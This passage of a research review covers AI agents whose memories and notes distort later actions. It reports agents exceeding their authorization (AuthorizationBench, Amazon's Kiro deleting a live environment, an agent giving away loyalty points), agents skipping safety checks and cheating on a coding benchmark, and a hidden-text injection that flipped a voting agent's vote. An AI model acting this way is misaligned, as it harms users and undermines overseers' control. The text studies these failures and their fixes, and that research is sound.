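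New sessions then began with one of these notes and a much more serious task, in which the agent could find a problem if it looked. In one task, a $1.2 million payment run included an unverified account. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With a note, Sonnet skipped it 66 to 81 percent of the time and Opus 35 to 58 percent, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but they affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks.

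An agent may skip a check because its note is too broad or because it applies a good note too broadly. To distinguish these causes, Liang and colleagues gave some agents the full transcript of the original chore, which still showed what the user had been talking about. These agents skipped the check 10 to 60 percent of the time. On tasks with a single item, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as transcripts did. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts led to about as many unsafe actions as notes. More careful note-taking would therefore solve a good part of the problem, but agents also overgeneralize from an accurate record.

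In another version, the user said "you should prioritize speed here", and only 32 of 575 notes limited this to the task at hand. Dropping "here" is much like dropping "when the price difference is small" from the shopper's instruction, and it happened in a single session.

The percentages don't estimate how often this happens to real users, because Liang and colleagues designed the serious tasks to fall outside what the user had meant and loaded the note every time. A real system about to start a payment run might not retrieve a note about deleting files.

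Newer models are not consistently more careful. In a different test, users described being hurt by feedback that had missed errors, and the agents took notes. With these notes, Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, reported flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments. Without them, no model did so more than 4 percent of the time. Notes from legitimate repairs to software tests had almost no effect on Fable 5, but they raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on a coding benchmark from 29 to 74 percent.

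### Personal traits in unrelated actions

Agents can also let a user's personality influence decisions where it isn't relevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) wrote 105 scenarios that pair memories of the user's private life with a professional task. In one, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalog. The agent should check the data thoroughly first, but it may choose the "quick" setting.

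The researchers counted how many of the important settings changed for the worse compared with an agent that had no memories. Across eight models, 38 to 83 percent of these settings changed for the worse when the agent had memories of a relevant trait, such as impatience or thrift, and 5 to 12 percent did when its memories were neutral. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary. When they swapped memories between scenarios so the words no longer matched, 85 percent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41 percent for GPT-5.4.

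This was a deliberate worst case, since an automated process had rewritten the scenarios several times to make the effect as large as possible. But real tools have the same weakness. A scanner flagged about 10 percent of 6,062 real tools that agents can use as having settings of this kind. When the researchers tested 50 of the flagged tools in the same way, they produced the effect in 42.

Zhang and colleagues ran the 105 scenarios through three memory systems and OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. They scored the results differently, using a language model to judge how far each set of choices had gone wrong. Agents without memory failed in 23 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the model, so many failures have nothing to do with remembered traits. Agents with memories of traits such as being "risk-tolerant" failed in 37 to 97 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure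 rate rose from 23 percent to between 77 and 91 percent, while GPT-5.1's rose from 29 percent to between 37 and 49 percent.

"Cares about sustainability" is this kind of memory. If the shopper's agent also arranges her travel, it could book her on a slower train to a job interview because of the laundry products she buys.

### Measuring over-personalization

Over-personalization is when an agent uses what it knows about someone where it shouldn't. Hu and colleagues wrote 1,700 test questions based on long conversation histories from 20 people. They scored agents on whether they brought up irrelevant personal details, agreed with the user against the facts, or repeated the same answer to different questions. Adding memory to a model lowered its score by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. The more elaborate memory systems, which build a profile of the user, tended to do worse than simple retrieval.

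An agent without memory has an advantage on this test because it has no personal details to misuse. The drop therefore measures the harm memory does but not its benefits. The six models in the study, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also well behind current models.

How often agents misapply memories depends heavily on the model. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found that the median model wrongly applied memories from one part of a user's life to another in 53 percent of cases. When Zhang and colleagues ran such cases through working memory systems, GPT-5.1 failed in about 2 percent of them and the small Qwen3-8B in 71 to 81 percent.

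Xiang and colleagues studied two problems closer to the shopper's. One is scope, since a user who likes concise writing may still need a detailed report for their team. DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled 79 percent of such cases correctly when it could read the whole conversation history, but only 28 percent when it used Mem0, a popular memory system. The share of answers that wrongly followed the old preference rose only from 17 to 21 percent, so most of the extra errors probably came from information that Mem0 had lost or failed to find, rather than from over-personalization.

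The other problem is that an agent may follow a preference the user has since replaced. The same model did so in 16 percent of cases with the full history and 41 percent with Mem0. Even an agent that has the new preference may not use it. With another memory system, Qwen3-8B was given both the old and the new preference in almost 99 percent of cases, but answered only 24 percent of those cases correctly. If the shopper changed her instruction in June, an agent like this might keep both versions and follow the wrong one.

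Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, built a larger test from more than a million anonymized social media events, which they turned into the digital lives of 200 users. About 95 percent of the evidence in such data is implicit, such as lingering on a post or scrolling past it. A single skipped post is weak evidence, because the user may have been busy. The researchers therefore set a high threshold for accepting a preference as lasting, at 20 points for explicit evidence and 50 for implicit evidence. Each explicit act counted for one point and each implicit act for half a point, so reaching the implicit threshold took about 100 acts. By that standard, a shopper's failure to return a bottle of detergent is very weak evidence of a preference for it.

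The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 53.7 percent overall. Replacing the full history with a written summary helped one model hold back and made another worse at it:

| Task (score in percent) | GPT-5.5, full history | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering general questions without personal details | 85.2 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
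| Not mentioning a sensitive life event | 64.2 | 63.1 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Holding back where personal context is unwelcome | 78.5 | 73.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 |
| Keeping up with changed preferences | 73.1 | 79.7 | 63.7 | 67.4 |

Both models kept up with changed preferences better with a summary. Summaries also cost far less, because GPT-5.5 processed about 417,000 tokens per question with the full history and 5,300 with the summary. Few companies will therefore give up summaries to avoid these errors.

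### Attempts to fix it

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Dabas and colleagues instructed GPT-5.4 to judge whether each memory was relevant and ignore those that weren't. The share of settings that changed for the worse fell from 50 to 33 percent, still far above the 7 percent with neutral memories. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, a similar warning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by as much as 32 points when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but lowered them by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the model should have used the memory. Xiang and colleagues also found that asking the model "Are you sure?" made its answers worse on average with every memory setup they tried.

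Another approach is to filter memories before the agent sees them. Dabas and colleagues tried a filter that removed every harmful memory from their 105 scenarios, in which private life and work were unrelated. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 percent of the relevant memories and let through 10 percent of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory was that the user follows Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for planning meals because it implies that they are vegetarian. Hu and colleagues compared five ways of filtering or condensing memories and found the same trade-off. The methods that reduced over-personalization most, by up to 20 percent, often made the agent worse at recalling things it needed.

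Zhang and colleagues got the best results with MemGate, a small neural network that sits between the memory store and the model. It processes the request and each memory together and weakens the parts of the memory's embedding that don't suit the task, so that unsuitable memories rank lower. In OpenClaw running on GPT-4o mini, leakage between unrelated parts of life fell from 27 to 3.5 percent, and the agent's recall improved slightly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, failures in tool settings fell to between 26 and 29 percent, close to the 23 percent without memory. Excessive agreement with the user fell only from 33.5 to 31.5 percent in the GPT-4o mini test. GPT-4o mini also wrote MemGate's training examples and judged these results, so a test with a different judge would be useful.

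Filtering out irrelevant memories can't restore a condition that a stored memory has lost. If the shopper's note is only "prefers sustainable products", it will pass any sensible filter because it is relevant to every detergent order. To keep her limit on price, the system would have to store her original sentence. Chen's experiment with copying rules back into summaries showed that this is easy for a few standing instructions, but Liang and colleagues' transcripts suggest that agents would still sometimes apply her words too broadly.

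### Delegates and trustees

An agent that remembered its user perfectly would still have to decide how to act on what it remembered. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as the people they represent would vote, from trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in those people's interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment for their opinion would be betraying them.

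The shopper hired the agent as something close to a delegate, with a little discretion over prices, but it acted as a trustee when it donated her points. A delegate leaves the user in control but will repeat her mistakes, including ones she would be glad to have prevented. A trustee might prevent those mistakes, but only if it knows her interests better than she does.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 simulated American voters, each with a biography written by GPT-4o. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a proposal. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no", on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of six five-year periods. The researchers then added up the estimates:

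$$U_{\text{yes}}(\alpha) = \sum_{t=0}^{5} \alpha^t\, u_{\text{yes},t}$$

They did the same for "no", and the trustee voted for the higher total. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose that over two periods, "yes" is worth 40 and then 80 to a voter, while "no" is worth 60 and then 55. "Yes" wins by 120 to 115 if $\alpha = 1$, but "no" wins by 87.5 to 80 if $\alpha = 0.5$. So whoever sets $\alpha$ can change the vote without learning anything new about the voter.

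On contested issues, trustees that gave heavy weight to the future moved toward the model's own opinion, meaning the answer it gave with no voter in mind. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its own opinion 57 percent of the time as a delegate and 72 percent as a trustee. For GPT-4o, the figures were 63 and 83 percent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. The shift was largest for Republican and low-income voters, so the people whose votes changed most tended to disagree with the model.

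Trustees also moved toward expert opinion on five topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 to nearly 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of the trustee role. But every model's own opinion already matched the experts' on all five topics, so a trustee that voted for its own opinion would have produced the same result. Showing that trustees deferred to experts rather than voting for their own opinions would have required a topic on which the model disagreed with the expert consensus.

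The voters were also invented, so nobody could say whether a trustee had served them well. A real user could object, but she might not notice her agent favoring its own views if its reasons sounded sensible each time.

### A personal voting agent

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andy Hall describes testing an AI agent as his own delegate. He worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on how companies should be run, including that he likes transparency and distrusts concentrated power. He then asked the agent how to vote on a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. It recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given.

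Next, Hall added text to the proposal that the agent could see but a human reader couldn't. In it, he claimed that large investors and the main advisory firms supported the proposal, and told the agent to vote for it. The agent switched its vote to yes, although Hall's views and instructions hadn't changed. The change came from a document written by someone with an interest in the result. Most product pages that a shopping agent reads are also written by someone with an interest in what it chooses. Hall describes a single proposal and notes that current models often detect this trick, so the example shows that such an agent can fail but not how often.

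Hall also built an agent to imitate ISS, one of two firms that dominate advising shareholders how to vote. With the right prompt, it agreed with ISS on more than 90 percent of 35 real proposals. This agent was harder to manipulate, though it reversed its position on a proposal about diversity reporting at Disney after Hall added a visible section claiming that major investors backed the proposal.

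The agent also agreed with ISS noticeably more or less often depending on whether its instructions emphasized "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability." Someone writing these instructions could easily choose either phrase without realizing that the choice would change some of their votes.

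## Experiments on limits of authority and requests for permission

An agent can remember an instruction word for word and still do something the user never asked for. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent returns its suggestions, but it has also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails were promotions, so Emily lost nothing she needed.

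An agent that exceeds its authority without causing harm would pass most safety tests, because these check for harm. Zhang and colleagues built AuthorizationBench to test whether agents exceed their authority, even when they cause no harm.

### Writing down what the user did not authorize

Each task in AuthorizationBench has an "authorization contract" with three parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = (I, \mathcal{C}, \mathcal{O})$$

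$I$ is the user's instruction. A run counts as complete if the agent achieves at least one result in the list $\mathcal{C}$, and as overreach if it takes at least one action in $\mathcal{O}$, a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorize.

In one case, a user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code on the forum, then reports the correct fix. The fix is in $\mathcal{C}$ and the post is in $\mathcal{O}$, so the agent completes the task and overreaches in the same run.

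Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which agents went beyond their instructions. They expanded these to 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The simulation never blocks the unauthorized action, but the agent can always finish the task without it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions but doesn't volunteer where the limits are.

Because the list of overreaching actions, $\mathcal{O}$, is fixed in advance, the test misses any overreach that isn't on it. An agent that emailed the code to a stranger instead of posting it would pass. The limits can also be debatable. In one task, the user told the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows, and the AI agent also included the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer counted this as overreach, but the language model that scored the runs did not. The reviewer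 and the model agreed on 97 of the 100 runs they both judged.

### Overreach in one run out of five

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). The agents overreached in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs across these 24 configurations. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 percent for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness.

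Task completion was almost useless for judging whether an agent had stayed within its authority. Agents overreached in 19.1 percent of completed runs. GLM 5.3 completed about 95 percent of its tasks and had the highest overreach rate of the four models.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorization in one of them. That seems too strong, because every task was derived from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and each one puts the agent under some pressure to do so again. Ordinary tasks, such as ordering detergent, would create that pressure far less often. The figures are better suited to comparing agents and conditions than to predicting how often a user will have this problem.

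On average, models overreached about as often with more reasoning, in 19.3 percent of runs at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0 to 13.9 percent with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2 to 19.6 percent. Perhaps a model that thinks longer finds both more reasons to stop and more actions that look helpful.

The agents also weren't much more careful when overreaching would do direct harm. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they overreached in 17.9 percent of runs when the unauthorized action would do such harm and in 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

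In another 87 pairs, one version of the task contained malicious text that tried to manipulate the agent, and the other contained an ordinary pressure. The agents overreached in 17.6 percent of runs with malicious text and 23.5 percent with ordinary pressure. The ordinary pressures included an expired instruction that still seemed to apply, an urgent item just outside the task, and a permitted route that took more steps than a shortcut. The difference is probably because developers train models to resist planted commands, and ordinary pressures don't look like attacks. The store's offer to convert the shopper's expiring loyalty points was a pressure of this kind.

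Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. Agents overreached at least once in 24.3 percent of these sets of three. If each run had an independent 19.2 percent risk, the figure would have been about 47 percent. Overreach therefore seems concentrated in particular combinations of agent and task. An agent that has handled one kind of task properly will probably do so again, but its record is much weaker evidence of how it will handle a different kind.

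### Agents that asked first

Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They overreached in 14.0 percent of those runs and in 21.6 percent of the rest. Overreach was less common in runs with a consultation for every model and harness, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and task domain.

The agents decided for themselves when to ask, so the results do not show that requiring them to ask would prevent a third of all overreach. An agent usually asks because it has noticed that it may be near a limit, and an agent that has noticed a limit is more likely to respect it whether or not it asks. Some tasks also have more obvious limits, which could lead to both more questions and less overreach. The analysis adjusted for domain, such as travel or finance, but not for the individual task.

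The differences between models fit this explanation. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked for permission in only 8.3 percent of its runs. It overreached in 2 percent of the runs in which it asked (3 of 143) and in 21 percent of those in which it did not. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6 percent of its runs, and it overreached in 15 percent of the runs in which it asked and 20 percent of the others. A model that rarely asks may do so only when the limit is obvious.

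Agents also asked too late. In 214 of the 313 overreaching runs that included a question, the first question came after the first overreach. Without those 214 runs, the overreach rate among agents that asked questions would fall to about 5 percent, but the comparison would be unfair because it would exclude only runs in which the agent had overreached.

The simulated user was also an unusually good supervisor, because it always replied and had instructions to refuse every unauthorized action the agent proposed. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers need to study real users before concluding from the association that asking has a causal benefit.

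Each run lasted at most about five minutes and 35 turns. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such short tasks don't represent long delegation, and that failures which emerge over days or repeated sessions may not appear. The benchmark therefore measures single violations of a fixed limit, not gradual drift. It could have detected the donation of the shopper's points, but probably not the $12.90 detergent.

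### What an agent can do and what it was asked to do

Emily's agent could delete emails because it had access to her inbox. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) distinguishes between $P$, the set of all actions the software permits, and $D$, a smaller subset of actions that someone has assigned to the agent. An agent exceeds its assignment when it changes something through an action that is in $P$ but not in $D$.

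Kanchi tested eight models in two simulated workplaces. In each, two agents had separate jobs but were technically able to interfere with each other's work. Permission alone rarely led them to interfere. Interference depended mostly on whether the software listed the interfering action among the agent's options, how strongly the agents were competing, and whether the software stated the action's benefit.

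The shopper's agent wasn't competing with anyone, so the result doesn't transfer directly. But the agent had been able to give away points since January, and it did so only after the store showed it the option.

Two newer models refused to interfere with the other agent's work even when the option was listed and profitable. Their stated reasons were mostly that interfering would be harmful or unfair, and much less often that the work wasn't theirs to touch. An agent that holds back only to avoid harm or unfairness has little reason not to donate to a reforestation charity, because the donation looks generous.

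Kanchi also tested a separate check that compared each action with the assignment before allowing it. The check stopped agents from acting on each other's work, but an agent could still delay the other by exaggerating the urgency of its own job, which it was allowed to manage. Similarly, in the detergent example, such a check can confirm that the agent is buying a household product, but not that the price still fits the January instruction.

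In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, several participants said their agents did more than asked, though only within the workspace the participants had opened to them. The study also notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. Refusing one action may therefore not stop an agent from pursuing the same result another way.

### People supervising 18 actions

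The simulated user in AuthorizationBench refused every unauthorized action, but real people often approve such actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Everyone saw the same 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the jobs the user had assigned, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those jobs and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

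One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model had sorted the actions beforehand, so that eight went ahead automatically and the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, went to the participant for a decision. The remaining participants each wrote a policy before the day began, deciding whether the assistant could act alone, had to ask or must never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

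| | Approved every action | Automated review | Wrote their own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Permission requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests to overreach that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own policy blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some of the policy group later, without random assignment, but found a similar pattern among randomly assigned participants.

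The policies were weak because they left most decisions for later. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Policy writers approved a larger share of requests for each of the seven overreaching actions. For reading private messages, 74 percent of those asked said yes, compared with 35 percent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Selection may explain some of this gap, because the policy writers most opposed to an action could choose "never" and avoid receiving a request. But selection can't explain their lower blocking rate, which counts all seven actions for everyone. The study doesn't establish why policy writers approved more. Perhaps people see a request that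 follows from their own rule as a sign that the system is working properly rather than as a warning.

Approved actions arguably aren't overreach, since the user has just authorized them. When the assistant asked 31 policy writers whether it could call the airport to confirm a flight, all of them said yes, which hardly seems like a failure of oversight. The participants also weren't spending their own money or exposing their own messages, so they risked nothing by saying yes.

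Before the simulated day, participants had said how they wanted an assistant to handle actions like the ones it later asked about. Policy writers then received 56 requests to allow overreaching actions of a kind they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have tapped "allow" without much thought. An agent can't tell which from the approval alone, so it would be guessing if it treated the approval as a lasting preference.

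Participants felt highly in control under all three arrangements, including the one that blocked the least.

### Approval fatigue

The people who answered the most requests in Yan's study also blocked the most overreach, so the study shows no sign of fatigue. But they answered only 18 requests, spending about eight seconds on each. Coding agents can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), and some users respond by letting the agent do everything without asking. Many requests are also hard to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

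In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" to dismiss them. The sample is very small, and the researchers recruited it through departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn. Still, this habit is especially risky when agents drift gradually, because a permission granted in one impatient click stays in force.

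Giving people better choices may help. When the researchers' own tool offered limited permissions, people granted them 3.5 times as often as they did with the ordinary requests. They could also write rules such as "only send emails to @acme.com addresses". This reduces both the number of questions and how much each answer allows.

Fatigue also makes approvals misleading evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. An agent that learns from approvals could then mistake the user's exhaustion for a preference and ask even less often. None of these studies followed the same people's approvals over months, so how quickly this would happen is unknown.

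People may also stop checking because the system's good work so far gives them a sensible reason to trust it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom checked less after the system had done well. One described examining its work at first, then handing the work over once it seemed to be doing a good job. The shopper also stopped checking after her first few orders, which came before any drift.

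### Noticing that something needs a decision

Even an alert supervisor can miss a problem when the agent's work appears to succeed. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a hidden defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem.

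Gradual drift can go unnoticed if the only check is whether a task succeeded. For example, an agent may order detergent that arrives and cleans the clothes, and the payment may go through, even though the price has moved away from the user's instruction.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. Strategies that involved agreeing on a plan before the agent started seemed to prevent some problematic actions, but they didn't improve people's success at intervening by as much once such an action was visible. Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they could recognize that the moment needed their judgment.

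This finding suggests that more user involvement isn't enough, because a user could watch every order go through and still not know which one to question. In December, "Convert expiring points?" looks routine, but the same action is much harder to overlook when the agent asks, "Give away $40 that you have not told me to spend?"

### How often to interrupt

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of questions as a problem of saving time. An early mistake can ruin everything after it if the user checks only at the end, but an agent whose every step must be checked saves the user little work. One participant in the preliminary study said that someone who has to check each step might as well do the job alone.

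A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Suppose a task has 30 steps of 20 seconds each, every step has an independent 5 percent chance of going wrong, and a check takes 30 seconds. The user always spots a mistake, and the agent then repeats everything since the last successful check. With a check after every $k$ steps, the expected time in seconds is

$$\frac{30}{k} \times \frac{20k + 30}{0.95^k}$$

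Checking every step takes about 26 minutes, and checking only at the end takes about 49. Checking every five steps takes about 17 minutes, which is close to the best possible.

Zhou and colleagues developed a model for placing intermediate checkpoints based on the expected time people need to confirm, diagnose, correct and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54 percent less time with intermediate checks than with the usual practice of confirming at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

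The result supports spacing questions out, but it comes from tasks in which people could find and repair mistakes. The simplified calculation depends even more on users finding mistakes, because it assumes they always do. If each detergent order looks fine compared with the last one, a user who checks every five orders will find nothing wrong, however well timed the checks are.

### Every time, by category or when the task changes

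In Yan's study, asking for permission every time protected people best, but they still approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions. The protection would probably weaken over a year of shopping as the number of requests grew. Huang pointed out that approving operations one by one also keeps people from seeing the overall outcome. Asking every time makes most sense for actions that are rare, important and hard to undo.

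Asking permission by category reduces the number of requests, but only "always" and "never" rules settle anything in advance. Yan's participants had good reason to avoid both, because they didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and their "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. A rule about spending money also applies equally to the $10.50 detergent and the $12.90 one.

Software would also have to sort actions into the right categories. Yan built a classifier for this using Claude Sonnet 5. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Categories work best for actions a user can safely rule out. If the shopper had set a rule in January against giving anything away, it would have saved her points.

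An old permission is weakest when the task changes, so that would be a useful time for an agent to ask again. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes requiring new authorization at important transitions between tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that users oversee changes to the terms of delegation instead of approving individual actions.

No experiment here compares this approach with the other two, so the case for it is indirect. AuthorizationBench suggests that a good record on one kind of task is weak evidence about another, and the studies of supervision suggest that people do better with fewer, clearer questions.

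Deciding what counts as a change is difficult. An agent that has gradually reinterpreted its instruction may not see the next step as a change, so Soto wants the surrounding system to decide instead. Software can easily distinguish a donation from a purchase. The coffee switch is harder to detect because only the reason for the purchase changed.

Buying detergent remained the same task throughout, so the system would need a limit on how far it could depart in total from the instruction. Wee argues in *Agentic AI and the Ship of Theseus* that a business agent's authority should stay tied to the last mandate the business expressly approved. Under that rule, the shopper's agent would compare each price with that of the ordinary detergent until she agreed to something else.

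With a limit of 5 percent, the $10.50 detergent would pass in January and the $11.20 one would prompt a question in April. If she said no, the agent would return to the cheaper product and have no reason to ask about detergent again. It would ask her about the coffee in November, provided the software detected the new reason, and about her points in December, for a total of three questions in a year.

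## Reports of deployed agents going beyond their instructions

The experiments so far used tasks that researchers had designed, mostly with simulated users and accounts. People using deployed agents have lost files, emails and money, and some have described their losses publicly. Researchers have collected these reports from incident databases, Reddit and X. The reports show which failures happen outside the laboratory but not how often, and few are clear cases of gradual drift.

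### 695 incidents from two databases

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew on two public collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Each entry summarizes a case and links to news reports about it. The researchers found 950 candidates among 3,754 records by looking for entries that involved one of 98 agent products, carried the tag "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title. They removed 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people dealing with it. The remaining 695 incidents date from 2016 to 2026.

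To sort them, two researchers described what went wrong in 200 of the incidents, grouped the descriptions into types, and revised these over more than sixteen rounds, ending with 12. An incident could belong to several types. They also coded how autonomous each system was when it failed. Autonomy was low if the user took part in every action, and high if the agent led and the user only delegated, approved or watched. The two researchers coded 139 incidents separately and mostly agreed.

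They checked 280 of the records their search had passed over, and 23 of them qualified. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of those that belonged in the set. None of the 23 required a new type, so the list of types is more reliable than the counts.

The table shows the types that correspond most closely to overreach, drift and expanding authority.

| Type of failure | All incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
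|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation (doing more than the user asked in the current task) | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Accumulated behavioral drift | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |

Boundary violation was the most common of the 12 types, with nearly five times as many incidents as drift. Most of the drift incidents also have little to do with an agent departing from its user's instructions. At low autonomy, the usual cause was that a system adapted to earlier conversations. Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned racist and abusive within sixteen hours of its release in 2016 because of what users fed it. ChatGPT began addressing people by first names it had inferred, even if they had switched off its memory. Only 13 drift incidents involved an agent working largely on its own, about 5 percent of the 242 high-autonomy incidents in the set. (Another type that develops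 over time, unhealthy dependence, mostly concerns chatbots.)

The figures for overextended authority need similar care, because some of the examples don't involve a gradual expansion of permission. In one, Microsoft Copilot kept returning stored material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had restricted access by making them private or deleting them.

Most of these incidents happened at high autonomy. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so they involve more capable products and different news coverage, and their larger number may not mean that permissions spread more easily when agents work alone. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences in the size of their counts.

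### Three weeks of discounts

An office vending business at the Wall Street Journal has been cited as an example of drift at high autonomy. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude managed the business for three weeks with the goal of making a profit. Customers repeatedly talked it into cutting prices and giving away stock. It set prices to zero, approved unsuitable purchases and bought a live fish, and the business eventually went broke.

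This was gradual drift, since the agent's decisions moved away from its goal while the goal stayed the same. Wang and colleagues note that the gap appeared in the accumulated results rather than in any single exchange. The cause is less clear. The agent could have measured each discount from the previous one, or it could have considered each plea on its own and been too easily persuaded. To tell which, someone would have to check whether customers got larger concessions by pointing to earlier ones.

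The pressure on the vending agent came from customers asking for favors, much as investors kept writing to the agent in the stock-trading simulation. The shopper's agent had no such requests to deal with. The vending business also had a balance that anyone could check, so its owners were bound to notice the losses. A household can overpay for detergent by 29 percent without going broke, so it might not notice.

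### Permissions that covered more than people thought

In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb was selling a keyboard through Muse, Meta's agent. The agent accepted a $600 offer and gave the buyer his pickup address, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Robb later realized that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, though he had expected it to keep asking him about offers. Meta said the agent had not breached its privacy controls, and that the company would make the permission prompt clearer.

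Robb's choice of "Always" widened the agent's permission. It turned a permission he expected to renew into a standing one, which covered a decision he thought he had kept for himself. This wasn't drift, because the agent's conduct didn't have to change over time. Whether it was also an overreach depends on whether the software's record or Robb's understanding defines the scope of the agent's authority. Meta's reply relies on the record, but a promise to make the prompt clearer suggests that the two could easily differ.

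Earlier that month, Meta had said that Muse needs permission for sensitive actions such as sending email or making purchases. Accepting an offer is neither of these, but it commits the user in much the same way. Robb could perhaps have backed out of the sale, but he couldn't undo the disclosure of his address.

An agent's permissions can also widen without anyone clicking to approve the change. Wang and colleagues recount a case from the AIAAIC repository in which Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug in December 2025. The agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Amazon had at least one similar disruption in the preceding months, but it tightened its review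 requirements only after this one.

In the Kiro case, a permission widened when access meant for an engineer's job passed to an agent with a much smaller job, and the agent then made a single overreach by deciding to delete the environment. Huang writes that Amazon's engineers had authorized the tool to help with coding, but nobody had authorized it to judge that deleting a live environment was the right fix. The case could equally count as a human mistake about access, since someone let the agent run with the engineer's rights. The same is true of the shopper's loyalty points, which her agent could give away only because she had given it access to her whole account.

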